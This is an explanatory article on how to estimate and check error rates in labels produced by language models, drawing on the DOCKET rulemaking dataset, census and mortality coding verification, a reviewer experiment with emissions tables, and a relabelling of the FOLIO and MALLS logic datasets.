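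Before submitting the paper, one of the researchers checked labels from eleven steps. For each step, they took up to ten items, spread across the label values, looked at the model's label for each item, and judged whether it was right (dependent verification). Of the 104 labels, 97 were right and 5 were wrong. The researcher could not decide on the other 2, one of which was about who wrote a comment that read "please see the attached file". The five errors were borderline. In one, the model had labeled a comment about vaccines "other" instead of "health".

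The researchers had not yet checked nine other steps in this way. Two of these steps label the change a claim asks for and the kind of argument it makes, and some of the paper's main findings rely on those labels. For example, GPT-5-mini asked for a provision to be modified in 86% of its claims, compared with 44% of people's claims.

Spangher and colleagues are unusually open about all this. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023), a survey of how researchers build datasets, found that only 18% of the publications with human annotation reported an error rate. In an appendix, Spangher and colleagues give the counts for each step, state that the annotator saw the labels, and list the steps that nobody has checked. Their main text is less careful and mentions 50 labels per step and more than one annotator. The appendix is the better guide because its counts add up.

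### Five errors in 102 labels

Suppose first that the 102 decidable labels were a simple random sample from one large dataset. The estimated error rate would be 5/102, or 4.9%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6% to about 11%. If the true rate were at the lower limit, a sample of 102 would contain five or more errors only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the upper limit, the sample would contain five or fewer only 2.5% of the time. In a dataset of a million labels, the interval corresponds to between about 16,000 and 110,000 wrong labels. The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises every wrong label.

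Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, recommend this exact method. They warn against the formula in many textbooks, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), which works badly for error rates near zero. If ten labels out of ten are right, for example, the formula gives an error rate of 0% with a margin of error of zero.

Larger samples narrow the interval slowly. For a true error rate of 5%, Klie and colleagues calculate a margin of about 4 percentage points with 100 labels and 2.75 points with 200. Once the dataset is much larger than the sample, its size hardly affects the margin, so 100 random labels give about the same margin for a dataset of a million labels as for one of ten thousand.

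DOCKET's 102 labels were not a simple random sample, however. Each step contributed about the same number, although some steps produced far more labels than others, and common and rare label values had similar shares within a step. The 4.9% therefore describes an imaginary dataset in which all steps and values are about equally common. For the real one, each group's error rate needs a weight equal to the group's share of the labels:

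error rate = W₁e₁ + W₂e₂ + …,

where Wₕ is the share of all labels in group h and eₕ is the error rate in that group. Suppose a model answers "no" for 95% of items and "yes" for 5%, and a reviewer checks five of each and finds one error. The unweighted error rate is 10%. If the error was a "yes", the weighted rate is 0.05 × 20% = 1%, and if it was a "no", the weighted rate is 0.95 × 20% = 19%.

Even a properly weighted average accuracy over all the steps would be of limited use, because each finding depends on particular steps. For example, counting how often agencies accept what unions ask for requires the right link between comment and response, the right agency stance and the right commenter type. If each is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all three are right in 86% of cases.

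The true error rates for single steps could be much higher than the spot-check found. The last column below gives the one-sided 95% upper bound, which is the error rate at which a result at least this good would occur only 5% of the time. The bound assumes that each step's items are a random sample.

| Result of the check | Steps with this result | Error rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| 8 right, 2 wrong | Links between responses and comments | 51% |
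| 9 right, 1 wrong | Links between claims and provisions; agency's stance; main concern of a comment | 39% |
| 7 right, 0 wrong | Specialist or general commenter; comparison of two claims | 35% |
| 8 right, 0 wrong, 2 undecided | Type of commenter | 31% |
| 10 right, 0 wrong | Matching of proposed and final provisions; type of change; comparison of framing and style; main concern of a model's claim | 26% |

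### When reviewers find no errors

The bound is easy to derive when a sample contains no errors. If a share p of all labels is wrong, the probability that n random labels are all right is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is 26% for n = 10. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−pn), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so the bound is roughly

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting new operations with no deaths or complications. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can rule out only a death rate above about 3%. Eypasch and colleagues advised using the rule for samples of more than 30. For ten items, it gives an upper limit of 30% instead of the exact 26%.

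To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of labels are wrong, a team needs to check 299 randomly chosen labels and find no errors. If it finds one error, it needs to check 473 labels in total, and if it finds two, 628. Showing that fewer than 0.1% are wrong takes 2,995 labels with no errors.

Small samples also often miss rare errors. The median sample in the survey of dataset quality was 200 labels. If an error affects one label in 1,000, a dataset of a million labels would contain about 1,000 examples of it, but a sample of 200 would have only an 18% chance (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰) of containing at least one.

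One of DOCKET's perfect scores comes from a hand check of ten matches between a proposed provision and its final version, all of which were right. When a second model reviewed this step, the researchers relabelled about 20% of the pairs. If 20% of the labels were wrong, a sample of ten would still contain no errors 11% of the time. The hand check may have used the corrected labels, so the two results do not necessarily conflict, but ten items are too few to show whether the corrections worked.

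### Rare classes, clusters and later changes

An overall error rate can be low while a small class is mostly wrong. Of the 8.27 million DOCKET comments with a label for the type of commenter, about 7.7 million come from individuals and only about 5,500 from unions. A simple random sample of 100 comments has a 6% chance of containing a union comment. To contain ten on average, the sample would need about 15,000 comments.

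Suppose the model mislabelled 0.05% of the comments from individuals as coming from unions. That would be about 3,850 comments, or 70% of those labelled as union comments, but a random sample of 200 from the whole dataset would have only a 9% chance of including any of them. Sampling by label value, as the researchers did, makes such mistakes easier to find, although ten items spread over seven types of commenter leave only one or two for each. It does little to help find union comments that the model labelled as coming from individuals, because they are among millions of others with that label.

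Errors can also be concentrated in one label value. Spangher and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare claims by models with claims by people, then had four other models rejudge 1,987 of the pairs. The other models confirmed only 18–33% of the "opposing" labels. They changed most of the rest to "related", meaning that the claims made different but compatible points. The finding about unions depends on the "opposing" label, but it may still be right, since models also agreed less with unions than with other groups when two other models rejudged all the pairs. All seven comparisons in the hand check were right, so the check did not reveal the problem with the "opposing" label.

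Some failures are concentrated in particular agencies. The small model that selects possible matches between responses and comments had an overall F1 of 0.69. It scored between 0.73 and 0.81 for four agencies, but below 0.1 for six others, including the FDA. These low scores are imprecise because the test data for the six agencies contained only 1 to 25 true matches each. If they are roughly right, the dataset is probably missing many true matches for these agencies. GPT-5-mini checks only the pairs that the small model selects, so it can't restore matches that the small model missed, and a spot-check of finished links can't find them either.

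Clusters also make a sample less informative than its size suggests. If one label in a document is wrong because the model misread the document, others in it are probably wrong too. When reviewers check m labels in each document, and errors within a document have a correlation of ρ, applying the formula for effective votes to each document shows that the sample is worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

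independently drawn labels. The audit of missed entities in the personal-information dataset covered 521 entities in only 25 records. Even a correlation of 0.1 would make them worth about 175 independent ones. Klie and colleagues avoid the problem by sampling larger units. In a dataset of names in news text, they count whole sentences, and a sentence is wrong if any label in it is wrong.

A spot-check also covers only the labels that existed when reviewers drew the sample. DOCKET relies partly on commercial models whose behaviour can change when the provider updates them, so the researchers recorded model versions and dates. They have not yet run the matching steps on the 30.6 million comments sent to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which make up 72% of the collection. Labels for those comments will need their own sample, as would any labels made with a new model or prompt.

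### Accepting or rejecting a batch

Sometimes a team only needs to know whether a batch of labels is good enough to use, not its exact error rate. Factories have long made this kind of decision through acceptance sampling. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, part of the US standards agency's handbook of statistics, describes how the US military used it for bullets in the Second World War. The military could not test every bullet without using them all up, but shipping them untested risked failures in battle.

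Under a sampling plan, an inspector checks n random items and accepts the batch if at most c of them are faulty. The plan's operating curve gives the probability of acceptance for each true error rate p. For a large batch with no errors allowed (c = 0), that probability is (1 − p)ⁿ. The table compares two plans.

| True error rate | Chance of passing: no errors allowed in 100 labels | Chance of passing: up to five errors allowed in 300 labels |
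|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 61% | 99.6% |
| 1% | 37% | 92% |
| 2% | 13% | 44% |
| 3% | 5% | 11% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

Checking 100 labels and allowing no errors stops most bad batches, but it also rejects 63% of batches in which only 1% of labels are wrong. Inspectors call the chance of rejecting a good batch the producer's risk and the chance of accepting a bad one the consumer's risk. If a good batch has 1% of its labels wrong and a bad one has 3%, checking 300 labels and allowing five errors cuts the producer's risk from 63% to 8% but raises the consumer's risk from 5% to 11%. Lowering both risks requires a larger sample.

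The chance that an accepted batch is bad depends on the share of incoming batches that are bad, as well as on the consumer's risk. Suppose half of all batches have an error rate of 1% and the other half, the bad ones, have 3%. If reviewers check 100 labels per batch and allow no errors, about 12% of the accepted batches are bad. If nine in ten incoming batches are bad, more than half of the accepted ones are too.

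Reviewers can save work by checking labels one at a time and stopping once the evidence is strong enough to accept or reject the batch. Klie and colleagues simulated this on two datasets with known errors, using a plan meant to accept batches with 2% wrong and reject those with 5% wrong. For film reviews with about 2% of labels wrong, a fixed sample needed 305 labels, and stopping early cut this to 155 on average. For names labelled in news text, where 6.4% of sentences had an error, it cut the number from 278 to 98. Most samples of the film reviews passed, and nearly all samples of the news text failed. The saving is smaller when the error rate lies between the two thresholds, because it takes more labels to build a clear case for accepting or rejecting.

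Resubmitting a rejected batch without improving it can get it accepted by chance, just as regenerating a label until a verifier accepts it can let a wrong label through. If 3% of the labels are wrong and reviewers accept the batch only when they find no errors in a sample of 100, the batch has a 5% chance of passing with each new sample. It has a 39% chance of passing at least once in ten samples.

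### Using the same sample twice

Suppose 500 of 10,000 labels are wrong, and reviewers find and correct five errors in a random sample of 100. The sample now has no errors, but the dataset still has 495, so its error rate has fallen only from 5% to 4.95%. The useful estimate of that rate is the 5% measured in the sample before the corrections. If the five errors have a common cause and the team corrects it throughout the dataset, the true rate may fall much further, but the team would need a new sample to measure the improvement.

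Fang and colleagues' warning about tuning a prompt on the test items also applies to spot-checks. Some prompt revisions fix a general problem, but others work only on the items people have already checked.

Spangher and colleagues tested their matching prompt on 274 items from the FCC's 2017 decision on net neutrality, in which the agency, unusually, cited individual comments. At first, GPT-5-mini agreed with the reference labels on 67% of the items. It had been treating comments that opposed a position as if they did not address it. After the researchers told it that opposing comments also count, agreement rose to 96%. The mistake was a general one, so much of the improvement is probably real. But the 96% was measured on the same items that exposed the mistake, and all of them concern one decision by one agency. Also, if most of the items were true matches, the model could score high even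 if it often accepted false ones.

Shrestha (2026), in *When Do LLMs Actually Help With Data Quality?*, describes a failed prompt revision. GPT-4o-mini was deciding whether entries in two shops' catalogues described the same product. It sometimes overlooked matching model numbers, so Shrestha added instructions to give them more weight, with two worked examples. He tested the new prompt on 67 pairs that GPT-4o-mini had got wrong and 50 controls. It fixed 28 of the 67 errors and caused one error among the controls. On all 2,194 pairs, however, accuracy fell from 95.1% to 92.0%, a net loss of about 68 correct answers.

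Weighting the trial results to match the full set would have shown that the revision was risky. Known errors made up 57% of the trial sample but only 5% of the full set, where the original prompt had 108 wrong answers and 2,086 right ones. If the new prompt fixed 28 of every 67 errors and broke one of every 50 right answers, as in the trial, it would fix about 45 answers and break about 42, an expected net gain of about three. The one-in-50 estimate was also imprecise, with a 95% interval from below 0.1% to about 11%. The full results imply that the new prompt broke at least 4% or 5% of the right answers.

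A team can avoid this by keeping two samples, one to read as often as it likes while revising the prompt and one to leave unread until the prompt is final. If the second sample leads to another revision, the team needs a new sample for the final estimate.

### Two hundred records checked blind

The public-sector pipeline in *From Pre-labeling to Production* belongs to Brasil Participativo, a website where Brazilians propose and vote on government policies. In April 2025, Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter model, sorted 10,186 proposals into 36 policy categories in about an hour and a half. The team used these labels as its reference for about six months before three experts checked 200 of them without seeing the model's answers.

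At least two experts agreed on a label for 159 of the proposals. The model's label differed on 79 of these, or 49.7%, with a 95% interval from 42% to 57%. The other 41 proposals had no majority label and were excluded. Across all 200, the model's error rate would be 40% if it was right on all 41 and 60% if it was wrong on all of them. Unclear categories may also explain part of the disagreement, because the third expert agreed much less with the other two (kappas of 0.34 and 0.32) than they did with each other (0.81).

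This sample needs weights too. The largest category had 1,642 proposals in the training data, while the three smallest had 23 combined. The experts' sample was stratified by category, but the study does not specify whether larger categories contributed more records. If each contributed about the same number, the 49.7% gives far too much weight to small categories, and the model may have done better or worse on the proposals as a whole.

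The contrast with DOCKET's 95% does not show how much difference a blind check makes, because the models and tasks were so different. Two checks within DOCKET are easier to compare. With the labels in view, the researcher approved all seven of GPT-4o-mini's comparisons of two claims. In a separate blind check of 52 such comparisons, a person agreed with 45, or 86.5%. But a model with 86.5% accuracy would get all seven right 36% of the time, so chance alone could explain the difference. In another blind check, the annotator confirmed 80% of 51 labels saying that a final rule had borrowed wording from a comment.

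A small blind sample is much better for detecting very bad labels than for showing that labels are good. If half of the Brazilian labels were wrong, the chance that ten random ones would all be right would be about one in 1,000. If an expert had labelled ten proposals in April, they would almost certainly have noticed the problem, which the team did not measure until October.

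## What people miss when they are shown a label: death certificates and emissions tables

The calculations for the rulemaking dataset assumed that reviewers recognise every wrong label. Statistical offices had evidence decades ago that reviewers miss some, at least when they can see the label they are checking. Census forms and death certificates describe jobs, industries and diseases in words. Clerks called coders give each description a number from an official list, which serves as its label, and other clerks check the coders' work.

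The offices used both dependent verification, in which the verifier sees the first coder's number, and independent verification, in which coders work without seeing each other's numbers. In independent verification, the office uses a rule such as majority vote to choose which number to keep, as Lyberg explains in *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden* (1986).

### Coding causes of death

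The US National Center for Health Statistics long used independent verification to check cause-of-death codes, as Harris describes in *An Overview of the Quality Control Program*. One coder coded a batch of about 2,500 to 3,000 records. Two others coded a sample of the same records without seeing the first coder's codes, and a computer compared all three sets. A code counted as correct if at least two coders had chosen it. If the first coder's error rate in the sample was too high, the Center had the whole batch coded again.

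Harris and French examined this majority rule in a study of mortality coding that the Center published in 1980 (Series 2, No. 81). All three coders agreed in 90.3% of cases, and their code was correct in 98.5% of those. Only two agreed in about 9% of cases, and the majority code was correct in slightly less than 80% of those.

These figures imply that independent verification misses errors too. If the three coders were equally skilled, the other two would have outvoted the first in about 3% of cases, close to the annual error rates of 2.8% to 3.0% the Center measured from 1980 to 1982. But in roughly another 2.6% of cases, the first coder's error would have been counted as correct because at least one other coder made the same mistake. The true error rate was therefore probably nearer 5% than 3%. Some of the uncounted errors may have been defensible, since about 2% of the medical descriptions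 did not lead to one unique code.

Verifiers who could see the first code tended to accept it. In some of the studies at the Center and the Census Bureau that Harris summarises, they accepted as many as 70% of the wrong codes, but they almost never changed a correct code to a wrong one. Dependent verification worked better for simple entries such as sex, age and place of birth than for medical coding, which requires long training.

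Even a strict sampling plan can pass many bad batches if the verifier misses errors. Under one of the Center's plans, a batch passed if the verifier found at most seven errors in 90 records. A batch with 14% of its codes wrong had a 5% chance of passing if the verifier caught every error, and a 71% chance if the verifier caught half. Harris and Lyberg both cite Minton's *Inspection and Correction Error in Data Processing* (1969), an earlier treatment of inspectors' mistakes. Lyberg also cites Minton's later work on how such mistakes affect sampling plans.

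### The Swedish census

In 1967, Statistics Sweden evaluated the dependent verification it had used in its 1965 census. Three especially skilled coders independently recoded a sample, and their majority code served as the reference.

| | Cases | Wrong before verification | Wrong after verification | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship to head of household | 1,147 | 19 | 9 | 53% |
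| Industry (three-digit code) | 548 | 80 | 53 | 34% |

The verifiers were least effective on the harder variable, where errors were also most common. Lyberg warns that the comparison may exaggerate their failures. The three skilled coders disagreed among themselves on 14% of the industry cases, and a census coder whose code matched the outvoted coder's was still counted as wrong.

Statistics Sweden's rule of thumb was that dependent verifiers, who see the code already assigned, leave half of the wrong codes unchanged. Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues (2012), in *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations*, likewise found that these verifiers miss at least 50% of the errors.

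Lyberg concluded that the best coders should do the first pass and the weaker ones should verify, which managers disliked. Suppose one group miscodes 10% of cases and the other 20%, and each catches half of the other's errors when verifying. Then 10% of the final codes are wrong if the better group verifies, compared with 5% if it codes first. The argument depends on weak coders catching errors as well as strong ones do, which Lyberg thought was roughly true in the census.

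### An experiment with ten emissions tables

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested how people check labels that they believe come from an AI. They recruited 2,784 US crowd workers to check figures from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. On each of ten screens, workers saw a table and a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and judged whether the statement was correct. Scope 1 covers a company's direct emissions, Scope 2 covers emissions from the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 covers other emissions along its supply chain.

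The researchers had in fact prepared the statements by hand, imitating mistakes that language models had made in an earlier project. Experts had already labelled the tables, so the researchers knew which statements were wrong.

| Error in the statement | Share of reviewers who caught it |
|---|---|
| Misread digits | 82% |
| Value from the wrong year or scope | about 77% |
| Value that the definition rules exclude | 31% |

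Reviewers could catch the first two kinds by comparing the statement with the table. To catch the third, they had to apply rules that appeared in the tutorial and at the bottom of every screen. Reviewers also rejected correct values because they lacked the necessary knowledge. For example, 79% of them misjudged a correct statement about BlackBerry; to see why it was correct, they had to know the difference between two methods of counting emissions from purchased electricity.

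Beck and colleagues had no group that read the tables without a suggestion, so their experiment can't show how many of the missed errors came from seeing a wrong answer and how many would have happened anyway because the table was difficult.

Reviewers were randomly assigned to one of eight groups in a 2 × 2 × 2 design. Half had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a statement, while the others only had to mark it as wrong. Half saw three wrong statements first, and half saw three correct ones. Half could earn a £0.75 bonus, on top of their £1.95 pay, by finishing among the most accurate 10%. The results cover the remaining seven tables, four of which came with a wrong statement.

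Requiring a corrected value made reviewers reject fewer statements, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct statements. In a simple comparison, reviewers with this requirement were slightly more accurate than those without it, at 68% against 66%. In a regression that accounted for the other conditions and for differences between reviewers, accuracy did not change significantly. The paper's abstract mentions the missed errors but not the drop in wrong rejections.

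The purpose of the review determines which effect matters more. In a dataset of 10,000 labels with 500 wrong, a one-point fall in the share of errors caught leaves five more wrong labels, while a one-point fall in the share of correct labels needlessly changed protects 95 of them. So requiring reviewers to correct the labels they reject could improve the dataset. But in a spot-check, rejecting fewer labels, whether wrong or correct, lowers the reported error rate. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the labels and another supply the corrections, so that rejecting a label creates no extra work for the reviewer.

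Neither the first three statements nor the bonus had a clear effect on any measure. Beck and colleagues take this as a sign that difficulty held reviewers back more than lack of effort did, although the bonus may have been too small or too hard to win.

Attitudes to AI were more clearly linked to performance. At least a week earlier, 1,230 of the reviewers had answered a survey on AI and automation. Those with less favourable views caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct statements. The pattern held after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent, but they could not assign attitudes at random, so another difference between the groups may explain it. The researchers point out that people who work on AI research tend to view AI favourably and may therefore miss more errors when checking their own systems.

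### The error rate that a reviewer reports

Let e be the true share of wrong labels, d the share of wrong labels that a reviewer catches, and o the share of correct labels that the reviewer wrongly flags. Out of all labels, a share e·d are wrong and flagged, and a share (1 − e)·o are correct and flagged. The reviewer therefore reports, on average,

apparent error rate = e·d + (1 − e)·o.

If 5% of labels are wrong and the reviewer catches 60% of them without flagging any correct ones, the spot-check will find an error rate of about 3%. A larger sample narrows the confidence interval but doesn't correct this underestimate. Three errors in 100 labels give a 95% interval from 0.6% to 8.5%, which includes the true rate of 5%. With 300 errors in 10,000 labels, the interval runs from 2.7% to 3.4% and excludes 5%.

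The next table shows the apparent rate when the true rate is 5%.

| Share of errors caught | No correct labels flagged | 2% of correct labels flagged | 5% of correct labels flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 4.1% | 6.0% | 8.9% |
| 60% | 3.0% | 4.9% | 7.8% |
| 31% | 1.6% | 3.5% | 6.3% |

The 4.9% in the middle is almost right only because two kinds of mistake happen to cancel. About two in five of the flagged labels would be correct, so a team that changed every flagged label would replace correct labels with wrong ones.

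If reviewers never flag a correct label, the true error rate is the apparent rate divided by d, the share of errors they catch. But d is hard to know. An apparent rate of 3% means a true rate of 3.7% if reviewers catch 82% of the errors, and 9.7% if they catch 31%. The DOCKET check, made with the labels in view, found five errors in 102 labels, which would imply a true rate of about 8% if the reviewer caught 60% of the errors. Missed errors also make a sample with no flagged errors weaker evidence. If the reviewer catches only half of the errors, ruling out an error rate of 1% or more takes 598 labels without a flagged error instead of 299.

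A pipeline's automatic checks can lower d by removing the errors that people notice most easily. Suppose 3% of labels contain misread digits and another 2% break a definition rule. With the detection rates from the emissions experiment, reviewers would report errors in about 3.1% of labels. If a program then removed every digit error, the reported rate would fall to 0.6%, about a fifth of what it was, while the true rate would fall only from 5% to 2%, or two-fifths of what it was.

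### Are rare errors easier to miss?

Over half of the scored statements in the emissions experiment were wrong, but in a finished dataset, a reviewer may read 50 correct labels for every wrong one. Research on visual search suggests that errors could be harder to catch when they are rarer. In a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues, people searching for a target in images missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later studies found similar effects in radiologists and airport screeners.

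If the same happened in label review, d would fall as a pipeline improved, and spot-checks would overstate the improvement. The evidence that this would happen is mixed. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search and found no consistent loss in people's ability to tell targets from other objects when targets were rare. But people wanted more evidence before reporting a rare target, so they missed more targets and usually raised fewer false alarms.

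This shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Reviewers in a spot-check seldom get such feedback. Caruso and colleagues also describe studies with the opposite result, in which people sorted items one at a time without feedback and applied a category more readily as it became rarer. Judging one label against a codebook seems closer to this sorting. Searching a long record for names that a model left out is closer to visual search, so the 2005 result is a better guide there.

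Some misses may also be easy to prevent. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that people missed far fewer rare targets if they could correct hasty responses. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) notes that allowing corrections has not worked in harder searches. A "back" button is easy to add, but it would not have taught anyone the rules for counting emissions. Researchers could measure the effect for labels by repeating the emissions task with only 2% of the statements wrong.

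### Hiding the label

A model's answer can't influence reviewers who label items without seeing it. In an experiment by Schroeder and colleagues with 410 crowd workers, people who saw a model's suggestions often adopted them, which shifted the distribution of their labels towards the model's. They felt more confident than people who worked without suggestions but were no faster, so showing the label may not save time on subjective tasks like these.

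Blind review also has a drawback. A disagreement can be the reviewer's mistake, so someone has to settle the disagreements. Suppose 5% of the model's labels are wrong, and reviewers mislabel 8% of the items the model got right but never repeat one of its mistakes. Their labels will differ from the model's on 12.6% of items, and the model will be wrong on only about two in five of those.

Reviewers who know too little will also repeat the model's mistakes without noticing them. In Lyberg's example from mortality coding, one instruction assigns code 111 to a certain diagnosis, and a later one changes the code to 123 if a second diagnosis is present. Two coders who stop at the first instruction will agree on the wrong code and outvote a colleague who read further.

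Studies differ in whether they show annotators the model's labels. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), a study of sentiment and emotion labels, two annotators first checked 40 texts with the model's labels in view and agreed with the model on 70–80% of them. The team then tried a blind round, but went back to showing the labels for the next 160 texts.

Annotators can also label first and then see the model's answer, as in *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what a text reveals about its speaker. This keeps an independent human judgement on record and still uses the model's answer to catch omissions. In the project's earlier routine labelling, people often found only about half of the cases that a later review confirmed. For example, they missed that an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!" was a sign that the speaker was vegetarian. That figure comes from items chosen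 because of disagreements, so people probably missed a smaller share across the whole dataset.

### Adding a second reviewer

If two reviewers each catch 60% of errors and their misses are independent, together they catch 84%. But reviewers tend to miss the same difficult errors. Suppose half of the errors are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer has a 90% chance of catching an easy error and a 30% chance of catching a hard one. Each reviewer still catches 60% on average, but together they catch only 75%. If the true error rate were 5%, they would report a rate of 3.75%.

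Studies of visual search disagree on how much a second person helps. In one study by Wolfe and colleagues, a target that one searcher missed was usually missed by the other too. A later study by another group found that adding a second searcher reduced the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. Agreement between two reviewers who have seen the same label is also poor evidence of quality, since the label may have influenced both.

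In 1982 the National Center for Health Statistics made independent review cheaper by using two coders for each sampled record and calling in a third only if they disagreed, which its earlier study suggested would happen in 6.7% of cases. This change, together with smaller samples, cut the cost of measuring quality by 75%. But with the smaller samples, a batch of mortality records with 10% of its codes wrong had a 30% chance of passing, up from almost none.

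### Planting known errors

A team can estimate d directly by mixing labels it knows are wrong into the sample and counting how many the reviewers catch. Adding labels known to be correct gives an estimate of o. Airports monitor their screeners in a similar way, using software that projects fictitious weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags. Statistics Sweden had a "master set" of records with known codes that could be used to test coders during production, although in the 1970 census it was most useful for training.

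Suppose reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors. The 95% interval for d, the share of errors they catch, runs from 50% to 70%, so an apparent error rate of 3% would correspond to a true rate of 4.3% to 6.0%, before allowing for sampling error in the 3% itself. If they caught 12 of 20 instead, the range for the true rate would be 3.7% to 8.3%. The planted labels take up reviewers' time, and the team has to remove them afterwards.

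Planted errors must resemble the real ones. If a team planted only misread digits and reviewers caught 82% of them, the team would raise its estimate of the error rate from 3% to 3.7%. But if the real errors were all violations of the definition rules, the true rate would be 9.7%. Errors found in an earlier review are convenient to plant, but they will tend to make d, the share of errors that reviewers catch, look too high, because someone was able to notice them.

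Planting known targets may also change how well reviewers work. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a rare letter T among Ls. They found more of the real targets when the researchers added 50 displays, each with a known target and feedback, to 250 ordinary ones. In a second experiment, students looked for both T and O. When all the planted targets were one letter, students did not get better at finding the other.

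In a laboratory simulation of breast screening, Chen and Howe compared adding planted targets with adding a second reader, at the same workload. Real targets appeared in 4% of the images, and planted ones raised the share of images with a target to 44%. People working alone with planted targets found more of the real ones than pairs did, but they also raised more false alarms, and the study found no convincing evidence that they were better at telling targets from harmless shapes. If label reviewers respond in the same way, planted errors will raise o as well as d, and a team will need enough known-correct labels in the sample to measure both.

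## Two logic datasets: sending people to the labels a model doubts

Checking a random sample of labels shows how many are wrong but corrects few of them. A team that wants to fix a dataset can instead have people read the labels that a model doubts. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two datasets that pair English sentences with labels, which are formulas in first-order logic. Researchers use the pairs to train and test models that translate English into logic, so that a program can check the reasoning.

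In this notation, ∀x means "for every x", ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then". One MALLS sentence is "A vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities." Its label was

∀x (Vacation(x) ∧ Relaxing(x) → (BeautifulScenery(x) ∧ EnjoyableActivities(x))).

This means that every relaxing vacation has beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities, which turns the sentence around. The corrected label is

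∀x (Vacation(x) → ((BeautifulScenery(x) ∧ EnjoyableActivities(x)) → Relaxing(x))).

### How wrong formulas passed the original checks

GPT-4 wrote both the sentences and the formulas in MALLS. *Harnessing the Power of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) describes two automatic checks. One program parsed each formula to check its grammar, and another checked that the words in the formula also appeared in the sentence. The vacation formula would pass both, because it is grammatical and uses the right words, though it arranges them wrongly. Yang and colleagues wrote that they had not checked meaning rigorously, and recommended the labels for training but not for evaluation. The dataset now has about 28,000 pairs, including a test set of 1,000 that its makers say humans checked.

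People wrote the FOLIO dataset, and Han, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2022) report that its 487 short stories took 980 hours of work. Each story is a set of premises with one or more conclusions, each true, false or unknown given the premises. A program checked that the logical formulas for each story were well formed and led to the recorded answer.

But a wrong formula can lead to the right answer. The formula for "Bonnie performs in school talent shows often" used the symbol Perform, while the premises used PerformOftenIn. Premises can't prove or disprove anything about a symbol they don't contain, so a program would return "unknown", which happened to be the recorded answer. Some formulas in the released dataset also fail the check. When Brunello and colleagues ran a logic solver on the original formulas, its answer differed from the recorded one 18% of the time.

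### Rechecking the labels by hand

A PhD student and a research fellow rechecked the 275 items in FOLIO's validation set and the first 100 items in the MALLS test set. Each took half, then checked the other's half, and they settled disagreements by discussion. They used a model only to suggest what each symbol meant, and verified its suggestions themselves. The second check caught some mistakes in the first. For example, according to a note on the story about Bonnie, the previous reviewer had wrongly added brackets, which were then removed.

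The team found wrong formulas in 117 of the 275 FOLIO items (42.5%) and 42 of the 100 MALLS items. The review experiments use these counts, but a table in the paper gives lower ones, 107 and 36. As a control, the team also checked 213 logic-course formulas that instructors had already validated with an automatic tool, and found none wrong.

The FOLIO percentage depends on whether a story counts as one item or as several sentences. The validation set has 202 single-sentence conclusions and 73 stories averaging about six sentences, and a story counts as wrong if even one of its sentences is wrong. Brunello and colleagues calculate that if each wrong story had only one bad sentence, about 18% of the 640 sentences would be wrong. This is a lower limit because a story can have more than one bad sentence. In Bonnie's story, the corrections changed at least four of the six.

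FOLIO was split at random, so its other parts probably have similar error rates. The MALLS figure is harder to extend to the rest of its dataset. If the 100 items had been drawn at random, which would have taken no more work, the 95% interval would run from 32% to 52%. But they were the first 100 in the file, and nobody has documented how the file is ordered. Yang and colleagues changed their prompts as they collected the data, banning words that had become too common and replacing examples from FOLIO with GPT-4's own. If the file follows the order of generation, early items may differ from later ones.

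Other researchers have also stopped relying on the raw FOLIO labels. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) uses a curated version of the validation set and cites another study that used a separately repaired version.

### Sentences with more than one correct formula

Some sentences can be translated into several defensible formulas that are not equivalent. "Peter's pets are all either monkeys or birds" may or may not allow a pet that is both. "Some pets are not mammals" may mean at least one pet or at least two. The reviewers flagged 45 FOLIO items and 48 MALLS items as ambiguous. For each common type of ambiguity, they chose a default reading, such as taking "either … or" to mean "one or the other but not both", and used it for the reference label. The flags let other researchers choose a different reading.

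Many of the errors are not due to ambiguity. The table with the lower counts shows how many of the wrong formulas belong to ambiguous items. Without the ambiguous items, 73 of the 230 left in FOLIO (32%) and 21 of the 52 left in MALLS (40%) have wrong formulas. The vacation sentence could also be read as a definition of a relaxing vacation, but the original formula would be wrong under that reading too.

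When a dataset has one reference label per sentence, a model can choose a valid reading and still be scored as wrong. The effect on scores varies by dataset. Against the corrected labels, Google's open model Gemma 4 31B was right on 80% of the unambiguous FOLIO items, and its overall score implies about 36% on the ambiguous ones. Some of that gap may come from long stories, which have more room for both ambiguity and error. In MALLS, where every item is a single sentence, the corresponding figures are 85% and 83%, so Gemma usually chose the same reading as the reviewers.

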